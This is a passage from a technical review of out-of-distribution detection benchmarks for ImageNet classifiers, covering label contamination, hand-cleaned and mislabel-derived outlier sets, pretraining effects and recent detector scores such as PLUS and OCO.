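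They measured the effect on whole datasets by testing a Vision Transformer on their samples before and after removing the contaminated images. On Species, FPR@95 fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. The Mahalanobis score improved more on both datasets, so contamination had made its advantage look smaller. For one strong detector on Species, more than 85% of the apparent errors were images that contained a known class.

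### Why a real model can beat the ideal one

Some models get an FPR@95 below 39.5% on SSB-hard, which the calculation for the ideal detector might suggest is impossible without cheating. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested EVA02-L, a large Vision Transformer, with 21 detector scores. On SSB-hard, ViM had the lowest FPR@95, at 33.1%. The best AUROC was 92.7%, compared with 79.2% for the ideal detector.

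The explanation must be that EVA02-L rejects many of the contaminating images, so that $a$ is well below 0.95. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested the model on the 208 images of SSB-hard that remained after Bitterwolf and colleagues had cleaned their sample. The lowest FPR@95 there was 24.0%, or 50 images, using the energy score. ViM can't have done better than that on the cleaned images, so for ViM $b$ is at least 0.240. Putting this into the formula gives

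$$a \leq \frac{0.331-0.584\times 0.240}{0.416}\approx 0.46$$

By this estimate, ViM accepted fewer than half of the contaminating images, compared with 95% of ordinary images from known classes. The estimate is rough because the 24.0% comes from only 208 images. Its standard error is about three points, enough on its own to shift the estimate of $a$ by about four.

The share may be so low for two reasons. First, contaminating objects are often small, partly hidden, in the background, or unusual members of their class. ImageNet-1K's test images usually show the labelled object in plain view, so a pole at the edge of a road scores lower. Second, EVA02-L was pretrained to classify ImageNet-21K, the source of SSB-hard, before it learned ImageNet-1K. It may have learned "rainbow lorikeet" and "lorikeet" as separate classes and still partly distinguish them. Vaze and colleagues noted in 2021 that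 their pretrained Vision Transformer benefited from having seen categories from the "unseen" splits.

Rejecting these images lowers the measured error, but the rejections are mistakes. If a picture really shows a lorikeet, a bird classifier that rejects it has raised a false alarm. A score below 39.5% on the full SSB-hard set therefore reflects false alarms on known classes as well as correct rejections of true outliers.

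About 24 points of EVA02-L's 33.1% remain on the cleaned sample, so contamination accounts for about nine. The 24-point figure is slightly optimistic, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best of 21 scores after seeing the results on the same 208 images.

### Cleaning by hand: NINCO and ImageNet-OOD

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", to avoid both kinds of contamination. They began with candidate classes from existing datasets and websites. Of the final 64 classes, 35 come from Species, a collection of wildlife photographs, and seven from a food dataset. The others include staplers, gramophones and water dispensers.

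They compared each candidate class's definition with those of the ImageNet-1K classes, using WordNet, the biological classification on the wildlife site iNaturalist, and Wikipedia. An outlier could not fit any of the synonyms listed for any known class. For example, ImageNet-1K has a class whose synonyms include "orangutan" and "Pongo pygmaeus". A Sumatran orangutan can't serve as an outlier because it fits "orangutan", even though the Latin name refers only to the Bornean orangutan. The northern elephant seal can serve as one because it lacks the external ears of sea lions, the nearest known class.

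They then inspected every image themselves instead of hiring crowd workers. Since nobody can remember a thousand classes, a program displayed the five known classes that a Vision Transformer ranked as most likely. They removed an image if a known object was even partly visible, if they were unsure, or if the outlier itself was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks. This left 5,879 images. A possible weakness is that the suggestions make it easier to spot the objects that a Vision Transformer recognises than the ones it misses.

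NINCO also comes with 17 sets of artificial images, such as plain black, stripes and random noise, that any reasonable detector should reject. Bitterwolf and colleagues keep these separate from the main score and suggest that a detector fails a set if it accepts more than 10% of the images in it. They also released the 2,715 images left after cleaning eleven older datasets, including 208 from SSB-hard.

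Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, objected that most of NINCO's images come from outside ImageNet, so a detector could pick up on differences in style. They therefore took all their outliers from ImageNet-21K, whose makers collected images in the same way as for ImageNet-1K, and removed ambiguous classes in several steps:

1. They removed the ImageNet-1K classes and everything above or below them in the WordNet tree. "Frozen dessert" had to go, for example, because it includes the known class "ice cream".
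2. They removed every living thing. WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones and misses many of the links between them. It doesn't connect "herbivore" to cattle, for instance, although ImageNet-21K's herbivore pictures include cattle.
3. They widened each known class to the most general concept that still kept it apart from the other known classes, and excluded everything inside it. The reasoning is that a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles might really have learned "animal" and "vehicle", in which case it is unclear whether a cat is an outlier.
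4. They spent 20 hours choosing classes that a person can tell apart from the known ones by eye, looking at 50 random images at a time. This excluded "viola", which is nearly impossible to distinguish from "violin" without seeing the two side by side. It also excluded "aqualung", since nearly all the pictures show a scuba diver wearing one, and "scuba diver" is a known class.
5. They spent another six hours removing individual images that seemed mislabelled.

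ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images in 637 classes. It is much larger than NINCO and closer to ImageNet-1K in style, but it leaves out many of the hardest cases. Removing all living things excludes giraffes and every unfamiliar species of bird, fish or spider. Widening the known classes also removes some of the objects most similar to them. A good score on ImageNet-OOD is therefore weak evidence that a detector can tell a new species from a known one.

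### Outliers from inside ImageNet

Fi-ImageNet-1k, which Rozumnyi and colleagues presented in September 2026, uses labelling mistakes in ImageNet-1K. These tests usually use the 50,000 images in the ImageNet-1K validation set as ID images, but some of those images show none of the thousand classes. Earlier in 2026, the ReImageNet project relabelled the whole validation set with the help of human experts and large language models. It left 2,597 images without a class, marking 474 as "no ImageNet-1k class" and 2,123 as "uncertain".

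Two annotators who knew the thousand classes well examined each of these images independently. Their evidence was a description by the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, the known classes that a vision-language model ranked closest, and a list of classes that people often confuse with the original label. Each annotator could call the image an outlier and name what it showed, say that it contained a known class, or call it ambiguous. If they agreed, the verdict stood. If not, a third annotator joined them, and the image counted as ambiguous unless all three agreed.

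The set contains 655 confirmed outlier images of 522 different things. Slightly more than half of the images (358) show something closely related to the class in the original label. For example, a tayra was labelled "weasel", a black-footed cat "lynx", and a diesel locomotive "electric locomotive". In other images the resemblance is only superficial, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool" or a hexagonal pattern labelled "honeycomb". Animals, which ImageNet-OOD leaves out, make up 58% of the set.

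Since these images passed through the same collection process as the known ones, a detector can gain little from differences in style. They are also difficult by design, because a person has already mistaken each one for a known class. If ImageNet's validation set contains tayras labelled as weasels, its training set may too. A classifier trained on such examples would learn to label tayras as weasels, and it would be somewhat unfair to call this a detection failure.

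The set has only 655 images, so the standard error of FPR@95 can be as high as about two points. That is small enough to tell that one benchmark is much harder than another, but often too large to tell which of the two best detectors is better.

### How clear is the boundary of a class?

Out of the 2,597 candidates, 962 turned out to contain a known class after all, and 980 remained ambiguous. **The annotators could not settle 38% of the images, even with reverse image search and a language model to help them.**

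Not all of the 980 images are cases of an unclear boundary between classes. In some, an object is visible but nobody could tell exactly what it was, while others are damaged, too blurred, or contain no object at all. They are also unusual, because ReImageNet had already failed to assign them, and they make up only 2% of the validation set. For most photographs, there is little doubt about whether they show a known class.

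Near the boundary, however, even confident judgements were unreliable. Of the 474 images that ReImageNet had marked as showing no known class, the new annotators confirmed only 205. They found a known class in 197 and considered 72 ambiguous. Although both groups were careful, the new labels may also contain errors.

Some disagreements come from the labels and can't be resolved by inspecting the images more closely. Whether a Sumatran orangutan is an outlier depends on whether one uses the English or the Latin name of the class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky give the example of "basin", an ImageNet-21K class for a natural landscape feature. It is technically different from the known class "lakeside", but many of the pictures could carry either label.

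The newer benchmarks leave out doubtful images. This is fair to the detectors, since those images have no correct answer to score against, but it means the scores cover only images that people could label. A detector in use will also receive doubtful images, and for those the best result may be a request for human review, whichever class the image belongs to.

### A known class hidden in the detector's own data

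*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, July 2026) describes a fault that inspecting the test images would not reveal. The paper tests a detector for scanned documents that measures how a network's features change when parts of the network are switched off. With memos as the outliers, the detector's AUROC was only 32.6%, well below chance, so it tended to rate memos as more normal than the known documents.

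This happened because the network had been trained on memos, and the detector's model of normal data included them. Someone building a difficult test may well choose a class that resembles the others and relabel it as "unknown", but forget to remove it from the training data. The detector then correctly scores memos as familiar, and this counts as an error on the benchmark. The contamination in SSB-hard is different, because there the test images contain known objects. Here the supposedly unknown class is in the data used to fit the detector, which can push the score below chance.

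Balachandran removed memos from the data and retrained the network five times. The average AUROC rose from 32.6% to 91.1%. He repeated the procedure with three other document classes and with newsgroup posts, for a total of 35 retrained models, and the scores below chance disappeared.

He also proposed a way to spot the fault without retraining. It compares two results:

- A simple linear classifier receives labelled examples of both groups and learns to separate the supposed outliers from the known data. If the network was trained on the class, this should work almost perfectly, because the network has already learned to tell the class apart. For memos, the AUROC was 100%.
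- Ordinary detectors, which see no labels for the outliers, try to do the same. If their model of normal data includes the class, they should do badly. Balachandran's limit is an AUROC below 65% for the best of them. For memos, the best was 63.4%.

He calls the combination of these two conditions the leak fingerprint. A new but very difficult class should fail the first. On posts about Macintosh hardware, for example, the ordinary detectors had an AUROC of only 51% to 60%, but the linear classifier also reached just 88.2%.

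To test the method, Balachandran created 20 cases with a deliberate leak and 32 without, using two types of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The fingerprint flagged 18 of the leaks and gave one false positive. Many of the cases share a network and a dataset, so they provide less evidence than 52 independent tests would. He then applied the fingerprint to 24 standard pairs of datasets. Only one tested positive, CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10, which has no such leak but is hard for the networks he used. A difficult pair can therefore test positive without being faulty, so a positive result is best treated as a reason to check how the test was built.

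Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raises a similar concern, because the backbone may have seen the outlier classes before. Unlike with the memos, however, the detector's model of normal data still contains only the known classes, and earlier exposure may even help the network separate outliers from them. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for such an advantage in NINCO, where most of the 64 classes overlap with ImageNet-21K. They found no substantial difference in how much pretraining helped between the overlapping classes and the rest.

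## How well do pretrained detectors do on the harder benchmarks?

When Vaze and colleagues introduced SSB in 2021, they also compared ImageNet classifiers from several families and found that those more accurate on the known classes were also better at detecting unknown ones. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 on SSB-hard and 0.63 on SSB-easy, and within the ResNet family it was at least 0.99 on both. This might seem surprising, since a network that fits its own classes very closely could lose the features it would need for anything else.

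Vaze and colleagues explain this through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other level. The usual training loss rewards calibration, so a network with fewer test errors is probably better calibrated, and its confidence should drop on images of new classes. This last step is weak because calibration concerns only images of known classes. A perfectly calibrated classifier that was never trained on giraffes could still label one a gazelle with 99% confidence.

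The finding was still useful because it meant that ordinary improvements in training would also improve detection. In a test with 20 known and 180 unknown classes from TinyImageNet, the published AUROC for MSP was 57.7%. Vaze and colleagues raised it to 82.7% by training the same small network for longer, varying the training images more and making a few similar changes. The best specialised method had reached 79.3%. Much of the apparent progress in open-set recognition may have come from better classifiers rather than better ways of spotting unknowns.

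On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with the maximum logit reached only 72.8% on SSB-hard. The Vision Transformer did better than expected from its accuracy, which raised the question of what pretraining adds beyond accuracy.

### What pretraining added on NINCO

In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues tested 26 ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, computing FPR@95 separately for each of its 64 outlier classes and averaging the results. The table gives results for some of them. "Cosine" stands for two similar scores based on the angle between an image's features and the average features of each known class.

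| Network | Pretraining | Accuracy | FPR@95, MSP | FPR@95, best score | AUROC, same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 81.1% | 69.5% | 57.1% (relative Mahalanobis) | 87.3% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K | 86.0% | 51.9% | 27.5% (Mahalanobis) | 95.0% |
| BiT | none | 78.0% | 78.8% | 64.1% (relative Mahalanobis) | 84.9% |
| BiT | ImageNet-21K | 82.3% | 67.8% | 40.7% (ViM) | 92.2% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | none | 84.9% | 66.8% | 53.7% (cosine) | 87.9% |
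| EfficientNet-B7 | noisy student | 86.8% | 63.2% | 55.7% (maximum logit) | 82.5% |
| ViT-B | CLIP | 86.6% | 61.9% | 49.1% (cosine) | 90.0% |
| ViT-B | CLIP, then ImageNet-12K | 87.2% | 50.2% | 40.1% (cosine) | 92.2% |

With MSP, more accurate networks generally had lower FPR@95, much as in 2021. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised accuracy and so helped MSP, but it helped most feature-based scores much more. For the ViT-B, it lowered FPR@95 by 18 points with MSP and by 32 points with the Mahalanobis score, from 60.0% to 27.5%. The pretrained BiT classified less accurately than several networks without pretraining, yet with ViM it detected outliers better than any of them. The nearest-neighbour score was an exception among the feature-based scores. Even on the pretrained ViT-B, it accepted 62.7% of the outliers, more than MSP did.

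Other kinds of pretraining gave high accuracy without the same benefit. In noisy-student training, one network labels a large set of images, here the 300 million in JFT-300M, and a second network learns from those labels. This made EfficientNet-B7 about two points more accurate, but its best FPR@95 got slightly worse. ViT-B models fine-tuned from CLIP on ImageNet-1K were at least as accurate as the one pretrained on ImageNet-21K. However, the better of them accepted 49.1% of the outliers, compared with 27.5% for the ImageNet-21K model. Adding an intermediate training stage on about 12,000 labelled ImageNet classes closed part of this gap. Zero-shot CLIP did worse still, with the larger of two models accepting 67.1%.

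### Failures by class

An average of 27.5% covers very different results. With the pretrained ViT-B and the Mahalanobis score, the best combination in the study, Bitterwolf and colleagues found several classes that the detector missed most of the time:

| Outlier class | Share accepted as known | Known class it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 98% | sea lion |
| Cat-faced spider | 91% | barn spider |
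| Donut | 84% | bagel |
| Chicken quesadilla | 73% | burrito |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 69% | carbonara |

The threshold accepts 95% of images that show a known class, so the detector accepted fur seals slightly more often than ordinary ImageNet photographs. Most people would need some practice to tell a fur seal from a sea lion, but most could tell a donut from a bagel. A pretrained ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, rarely did better on the classes where the ViT-B did badly, and it missed some that the ViT-B caught, such as the long-tailed silverfish.

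The fur seal photographs contain enough information to tell fur seals from sea lions. A ViT trained to classify ImageNet-21K, which has a class for fur seals, labelled 92% of the photographs correctly and only 6% as sea lions.

This breakdown is more useful than the average to a user who cares about particular outliers. If a detector is meant to protect a wildlife survey, its results on food don't matter much, and 98% on one species of seal might rule it out.

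### Plain white images

Some detectors that do well on photographs accept images with nothing in them. Bitterwolf and colleagues call their sets of artificial images "unit tests", after the small checks that programmers run on software. The table gives the share of plain images that each detector accepted.

| Pretrained network | Score | Black | White | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% |
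| ViT-B | Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ViT-B | ViM | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| ConvNeXt | MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt | Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt | ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On NINCO, ViM with a pretrained ViT-B accepted 32.6% of the outliers, compared with 51.9% for MSP. However, ViM accepted every white image, while MSP accepted none. ViM accepted only 0.5% of single-coloured images in general, so a test with random colours would not have revealed this failure.

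ViM, the Mahalanobis score and its relative version each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks, while the cosine scores did so on only seven. Pretraining generally reduced the number of failures but didn't eliminate them. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that a blocked or broken camera could easily produce such images. A separate check for blank frames would easily catch them, so the larger worry is that a detector with this kind of fault might accept other images it should reject.

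### Results in 2026

The most recent broad comparison is by Rozumnyi and colleagues, covering eight backbones and 21 detector scores. Each cell below gives the lowest FPR@95 and the highest AUROC that any of the 21 scores achieved on that dataset.

| Backbone | Parameters | SSB-hard | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 73.1% / 78.3% | 59.4% / 86.5% | 64.1% / 85.6% | 80.2% / 74.2% |
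| Swin V2-B | 88 million | 47.6% / 85.9% | 32.0% / 92.8% | 36.5% / 91.3% | 73.3% / 77.9% |
| ViT-B | 87 million | 49.9% / 87.8% | 24.2% / 95.6% | 33.5% / 93.3% | 69.0% / 81.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 46.9% / 86.8% | 26.3% / 94.7% | 35.5% / 93.2% | 69.2% / 80.3% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 198 million | 41.8% / 88.8% | 17.0% / 96.6% | 25.7% / 94.5% | 67.8% / 83.1% |
| EVA02-L | 305 million | 33.1% / 92.7% | 16.9% / 96.7% | 18.8% / 96.2% | 65.0% / 84.2% |
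| DINOv2-g | 1.1 billion | 48.5% / 83.7% | 29.3% / 92.5% | 40.7% / 91.5% | 68.7% / 77.5% |
| DINOv3-7B | 6.7 billion | 51.4% / 85.5% | 18.1% / 96.0% | 38.4% / 90.0% | 64.4% / 81.0% |

ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet-1K. The next five backbones were trained on labeled ImageNet-21K and then on ImageNet-1K, and two of them (ConvNeXt V2-L and EVA02-L) were first pretrained without labels. The two DINO models were pretrained on much larger unlabeled datasets and kept frozen, with a linear probe for the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes.

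Pretrained models have improved a lot on NINCO and ImageNet-OOD. Replacing ResNet-50 with EVA02-L cut FPR@95 on NINCO from 59.4% to 16.9%, removing nearly three quarters of the errors. The same change removed more than half of the errors on SSB-hard, even though known classes contaminate that set, but only about a fifth on Fi-ImageNet-1k. EVA02-L still accepted 65.0% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k outliers (426 of 655 images), and no combination of backbone and score had an FPR@95 below 64.4%.

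AUROC makes the same results look better. EVA02-L's 84.2% on Fi-ImageNet-1k means that an outlier scores lower than 84.2% of the known images on average, but it has to score lower than 95% of them to be rejected at the usual threshold. Many of these outliers therefore look less typical than most known images, but not atypical enough to be rejected.

Vision-language models used zero-shot were not far behind. With the best of seven scores, CLIP's base model accepted 87.0% of the outliers in Fi-ImageNet-1k. SigLIP 2, a newer and larger model of the same kind, accepted 71.8%, which is better than two of the eight backbones in the table. (Supplying names of possible outliers lowers its figure to about 51%.)

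### Size, accuracy and type of pretraining

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 22 more classifiers on Fi-ImageNet-1k, for a total of 30. The larger set makes it possible to roughly separate size, accuracy and pretraining.

Size explains little once a network is reasonably large. DINOv3-7B has 22 times as many parameters as EVA02-L but did only 0.6 points better, which is well within the sampling error for 655 images. Networks with about 87 million parameters ranged from 69.0% to 80.8%. Larger models tend to be better within a family. For example, among networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, EfficientNet-B0 accepted 82.9% of the outliers and the much larger EfficientNet-B7 accepted 74.5%. But B7 was also 6.5 points more accurate, so size may have helped only by raising accuracy.

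Accuracy still predicts how well a network detects outliers, but less strongly than it seemed to in 2021. Its correlation with FPR@95 was −0.61, where −1 would mean that more accurate networks always accept fewer outliers. Networks with an accuracy between 89% and 90% accepted from 68.7% to 77.1% of outliers.

The comparison includes seven pairs of networks that share an architecture but differ in whether they were pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The pretrained network did better in every pair, by an average of 4.7 points. The gain was 10.7 points for ViT-B and 6.8 for ConvNeXt-B, but only 1.3 or 1.5 for DeiT III, depending on image size. The pretrained networks were also more accurate in all seven pairs, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of pretraining from that of accuracy.

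The CLIP models give cleaner evidence. When CLIP-based networks were trained on the 12,000 labelled ImageNet classes before ImageNet-1K, FPR@95 fell by 3.4 points on average, while accuracy rose by at most 0.6 points. Labels for many classes therefore seem to help detection in a way that accuracy doesn't capture. DINOv3 had the lowest FPR@95 of all after pretraining without labels, so they aren't strictly necessary, but it used far more images.

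The training method also matters. DeiT III has the same architecture as ViT-B but a different training recipe. At the larger image size, both had 86.9 million parameters, were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and reached almost the same accuracy (89.6% for DeiT III and 89.3% for ViT-B). DeiT III accepted 77.1% of the outliers in Fi-ImageNet-1k, and ViT-B accepted 69.0%. Bitterwolf and colleagues found a larger gap between the two on NINCO, 47.7% against 27.5%. So developers have to test how well a backbone detects outliers, because they can't infer this from the backbone's size, accuracy and pretraining data.

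The per-dataset results also suggest that some backbones benefit from having learned the outlier classes. On NINCO, DINOv3-7B did better than three of the five backbones with ImageNet-21K labels, but it did worse than all five on SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from ImageNet-21K. Those five may have trained on some of the test images. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the DINO models also differ in being frozen and SSB-hard rewards some false rejections. But a score such as EVA02-L's 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD might be too optimistic for classes that are new to both the backbone and the classifier.

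### Choosing the best of 21 scores

The figures for 2026 are best cases, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best score for each dataset after seeing the results. For EVA02-L, the lowest FPR@95 came from Mahalanobis++ on NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k, from ViM on SSB-hard, and from NECO on ImageNet-OOD. (NECO measures how much of a feature vector lies within the principal subspace of the training features.) Someone deploying a detector has to choose one score without knowing which outliers will turn up. With NECO, EVA02-L would have accepted 71.8% of the outliers in Fi-ImageNet-1k, compared with 65.0% with Mahalanobis++.

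They also chose the detector separately for FPR@95 and AUROC, so the two numbers in a cell may come from different detectors. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, DINOv3-7B's FPR@95 of 64.4% came from relative Mahalanobis++, which is the relative Mahalanobis score with feature vectors rescaled to length one. Its AUROC of 81.0% came from a cosine score whose FPR@95 was 67.2%.

A poorly chosen detection method can accept nearly all outliers. With DINOv3-7B, the ordinary Mahalanobis score accepted 93.0% of them, close to the 95% of known images it is set to accept. Rescaling the features lowered this to 74.8%, and also subtracting the background distance lowered it to 64.4%. Methods that reshape the features or weights before computing a score were the least reliable. One of them, ASH, which zeroes the smaller features and rescales the rest, accepted 95.9% of outliers with ConvNeXt-B.

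Choosing the best score for each dataset makes every benchmark look easier than it would be in practice. This includes Fi-ImageNet-1k, so the conclusion that current detectors fail on it still holds. The size of its gap to other benchmarks is less certain. For EVA02-L, Fi-ImageNet-1k is 16.8 points harder than the hardest older set with the best score for each dataset, but 12.0 points harder with relative Mahalanobis++ throughout.

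### Images that people mislabelled first

Fi-ImageNet-1k is also an unusual sample because it contains only outliers that people once mistook for known classes, and none of the close outliers that they correctly rejected. The 65.0% is therefore not the share of all near-OOD images that a detector misses. NINCO and ImageNet-OOD are better guides to that share, though their classes were also chosen by hand.

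For the vision-language models, even images with a loose connection to their label, such as the cloudy sky labelled "wool", were harder than the outliers in NINCO. Rozumnyi and colleagues report results separately for the 358 images that closely resemble the original class, such as a black-footed cat labelled "lynx", and for the other 297. With the MCM score, the eight models accepted an average of 83.1% of the first group and 75.6% of the second, compared with 60.9% on NINCO.

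The 655 outliers make up 1.3% of ImageNet's validation set, even though people collected and checked the images with some care. Any organisation that builds a dataset in a similar way will probably end up with some outliers like these, and they are the ones the detector will be least useful for finding.

### New scores from 2026

Researchers continue to propose new scores, usually testing them on SSB-hard and NINCO under the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, designed a score called PLUS to be added to an existing detector. They start from the observation that a near-OOD image activates the typical features of its predicted class almost as a real member would, so measures of general strangeness miss it. PLUS looks for small deviations within those features:

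1. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each feature vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, learns 6,144 directions from the training images.
2. For each known class, the method selects the 16 directions that are most active on that class's training images. It then records the mean and covariance of the class along them.
3. For a new image, it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of the predicted class, using only that class's 16 directions.
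4. It puts this distance and the existing detector's score on a common scale and adds them, giving the distance half the weight.

Unlike the usual Mahalanobis score, PLUS gives each class its own covariance matrix, which is feasible because it uses only 16 directions. The gain disappeared when Shin and Kim replaced those directions with random ones, and only part of it remained when they used one covariance matrix for all classes.

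Dai, Chen and Yu (2026) take a different approach, called OCO, in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*. A network divides the image's features into six groups, which ideally correspond to separate objects or parts, and classifies each group separately. OCO then checks whether that combination of classes occurred in the training images. For example, "dog" and "cat" may have occurred together in training, while "penguin" and "camel" together would suggest an out-of-distribution image. OCO computes the detector score differently depending on whether the groups all receive the same class, a combination seen in training, or a new combination.

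The table shows FPR@95 and AUROC for some of these detectors.

| Network | Score | SSB-hard | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | MSP | 74.5% / 72.1% | 56.8% / 80.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ASH | 73.7% / 72.9% | 53.0% / 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ASH with PLUS | 70.6% / 77.8% | 52.0% / 84.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | MSP | 86.4% / 68.9% | 77.3% / 78.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | relative Mahalanobis | 84.9% / 72.8% | 46.5% / 87.2% |
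| ViT-B/16 | relative Mahalanobis with PLUS | 82.0% / 74.9% | 44.3% / 88.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | OCO | 76.8% / 73.2% | 60.8% / 81.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | OCO | 78.4% / 72.1% | 57.7% / 81.3% |

Shin and Kim added PLUS to 18 detectors on seven networks, and AUROC on SSB-hard improved in all 126 cases. The gains were largest for detectors that had been doing very badly. With the ViT-B/16, GradNorm, a score based on gradients, rose on the two near-OOD sets from 39.3%, which is worse than chance, to 59.4%, which is still poor. The relative Mahalanobis score, already among the best, gained about 1.5 points. PLUS sometimes made far-OOD detection worse, by up to 1.8 points.

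OCO had the lowest FPR@95 on SSB-hard among the ten methods that Dai and colleagues compared. On DINOv2, though, a method that collects likely outliers during testing had a higher AUROC on that benchmark, at 76.2%. Dai and colleagues did not include a Mahalanobis score. In Shin and Kim's experiments, the relative Mahalanobis score on a ViT-B/16 did better on NINCO than OCO did on either network. The two teams trained their classifiers differently, so these results don't show which method is better, but they make OCO's advantage on near-OOD images hard to judge.

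Pretraining makes a much bigger difference than any of these scores. On NINCO, adding PLUS to the relative Mahalanobis score lowered FPR@95 from 46.5% to 44.3%. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining a ViT-B on ImageNet-21K lowered its best FPR@95 on the same benchmark from 57.1% to 27.5%. The seven networks that Shin and Kim used were all trained only on ImageNet-1K, so it is unknown whether PLUS would still help a backbone as strong as EVA02-L.

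## Do good scores show that a detector recognises new classes?

The large gains on NINCO and ImageNet-OOD could mean that pretrained backbones help detectors recognise new classes, that the backbones learned the outlier classes during pretraining, or that the detectors are responding to the source and style of the images.

### Outlier classes in the pretraining data

In these benchmarks, a class is "unknown" if it is absent from the classifier's list of labels, even if the backbone saw it during pretraining. A backbone pretrained on ImageNet-21K may even have trained on the test images of SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD. The label-based definition allows this, but it makes a good score limited evidence that the detector would recognise as new an animal that appears nowhere in the pretraining data.

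*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) supports the idea that such exposure raises scores. It evaluates MSP on 54 models and finds that some pretrained models have a much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD than other models with nearly the same accuracy. The paper attributes this difference to pretraining data that includes examples similar to the outliers. However, broad pretraining also teaches a network more features, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

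NINCO allows a more direct test, because 55 of its 64 classes overlap with ImageNet-21K and nine do not. If exposure to the outlier classes were the main reason pretraining helps, pretraining should help much more on the 55 than on the nine. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested seven pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair share an architecture, but only one was pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The table shows the average reduction in FPR@95 from pretraining across the seven pairs, in percentage points.

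| Score | 55 overlapping classes | 9 other classes |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 13.9 | 7.1 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 13.3 | 13.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 13.5 | 21.2 |

With MSP, pretraining helped more on the overlapping classes in all seven pairs, which fits the result from the 54 models. With the Mahalanobis score, it helped more on the other classes in six pairs. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw no substantial difference overall and warned that the two groups differ in size and difficulty. With only nine classes in one group, a few unusual ones could produce either pattern.

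The strongest detector in that study, a ViT-B with the Mahalanobis score, was the exception among the seven pairs. Pretraining lowered its FPR@95, the share of outliers it accepted, by 33.8 points on the overlapping classes and by 24.9 points (from 56.6% to 31.7%) on the nine classes missing from ImageNet-21K. Exposure to the overlapping classes may have added to the gain, but the gain was large even without it.

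### When familiar outliers are harder to detect

Exposure to outlier classes during pretraining can also hurt detection. In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on backbones pretrained on ImageNet-1K, using other datasets such as CIFAR-100 as the known data. Their familiar outliers were new images from 30 ImageNet classes that the backbone had seen in pretraining. The table compares three ways of pretraining the same small Vision Transformer, with CIFAR-100 as the known data. Two of them, DINO and iBOT, don't use labels.

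| Pretraining | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 outliers | AUROC, familiar ImageNet outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 75.7% | 75.7% | 89.5% |
| iBOT | 78.5% | 74.4% | 55.5% |
| DINO | 76.5% | 73.3% | 56.6% |

All three networks detected CIFAR-10 images about equally well. On the familiar outliers, the network pretrained with labels did far better, while the other two performed close to chance, even though they classified CIFAR-100 more accurately. These figures use MSP, but most other scores computed from the probe's output didn't solve the problem either. For a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels using MoCo v2, switching from MSP to energy lowered AUROC from 49.2% to 34.9%.

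Miyai and colleagues attribute the difference to how each kind of pretraining arranges the features. Training with labels pulls images of the same class together, so each outlier class forms a compact cluster that probably lies outside the regions the probe assigns to known classes. Without labels, the images of an outlier class are more scattered, and some fall inside those regions.

For networks pretrained with labels, familiarity seems to help. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, a larger Vision Transformer reached 93.4% and 95.1% on two sets of ImageNet classes, but only 82% to 85% on three other collections of natural photographs. The collections differ in content, so familiarity may not explain the whole gap. CLIP scored between 61% and 72% on all five sets, although its web-scale training data probably included similar pictures.

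Miyai and colleagues detected the familiar outliers almost perfectly by ignoring the probe and measuring each image's distance to the nearest training images in the backbone's features. With CIFAR or food photographs as the known data, AUROC was at least 99.7%. These datasets may make the method look better than it is. CIFAR images become blurry when enlarged from 32 by 32 pixels, which could distinguish them from the outliers, and photographs of meals are easy to tell from those of most other objects. On NINCO, whose outliers are closer to the known classes, a nearest-neighbour score on a fine-tuned ViT-B did worse than MSP.

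*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) found that overlap between the test and pretraining data might also partly explain CLIP's strong classification accuracy on unusual natural images.

### Image source and style

ImageNet-OOD differs little in style from ImageNet-1K, so it can show how much a detector depends on style differences. Yang and colleagues, who built it, compared nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. They also used OpenImage-O, whose outliers come from a collection outside ImageNet, and ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of known classes. The table shows average AUROC for six of the scores. In the last column, the sketches count as ID and the new classes in ImageNet-OOD count as outliers.

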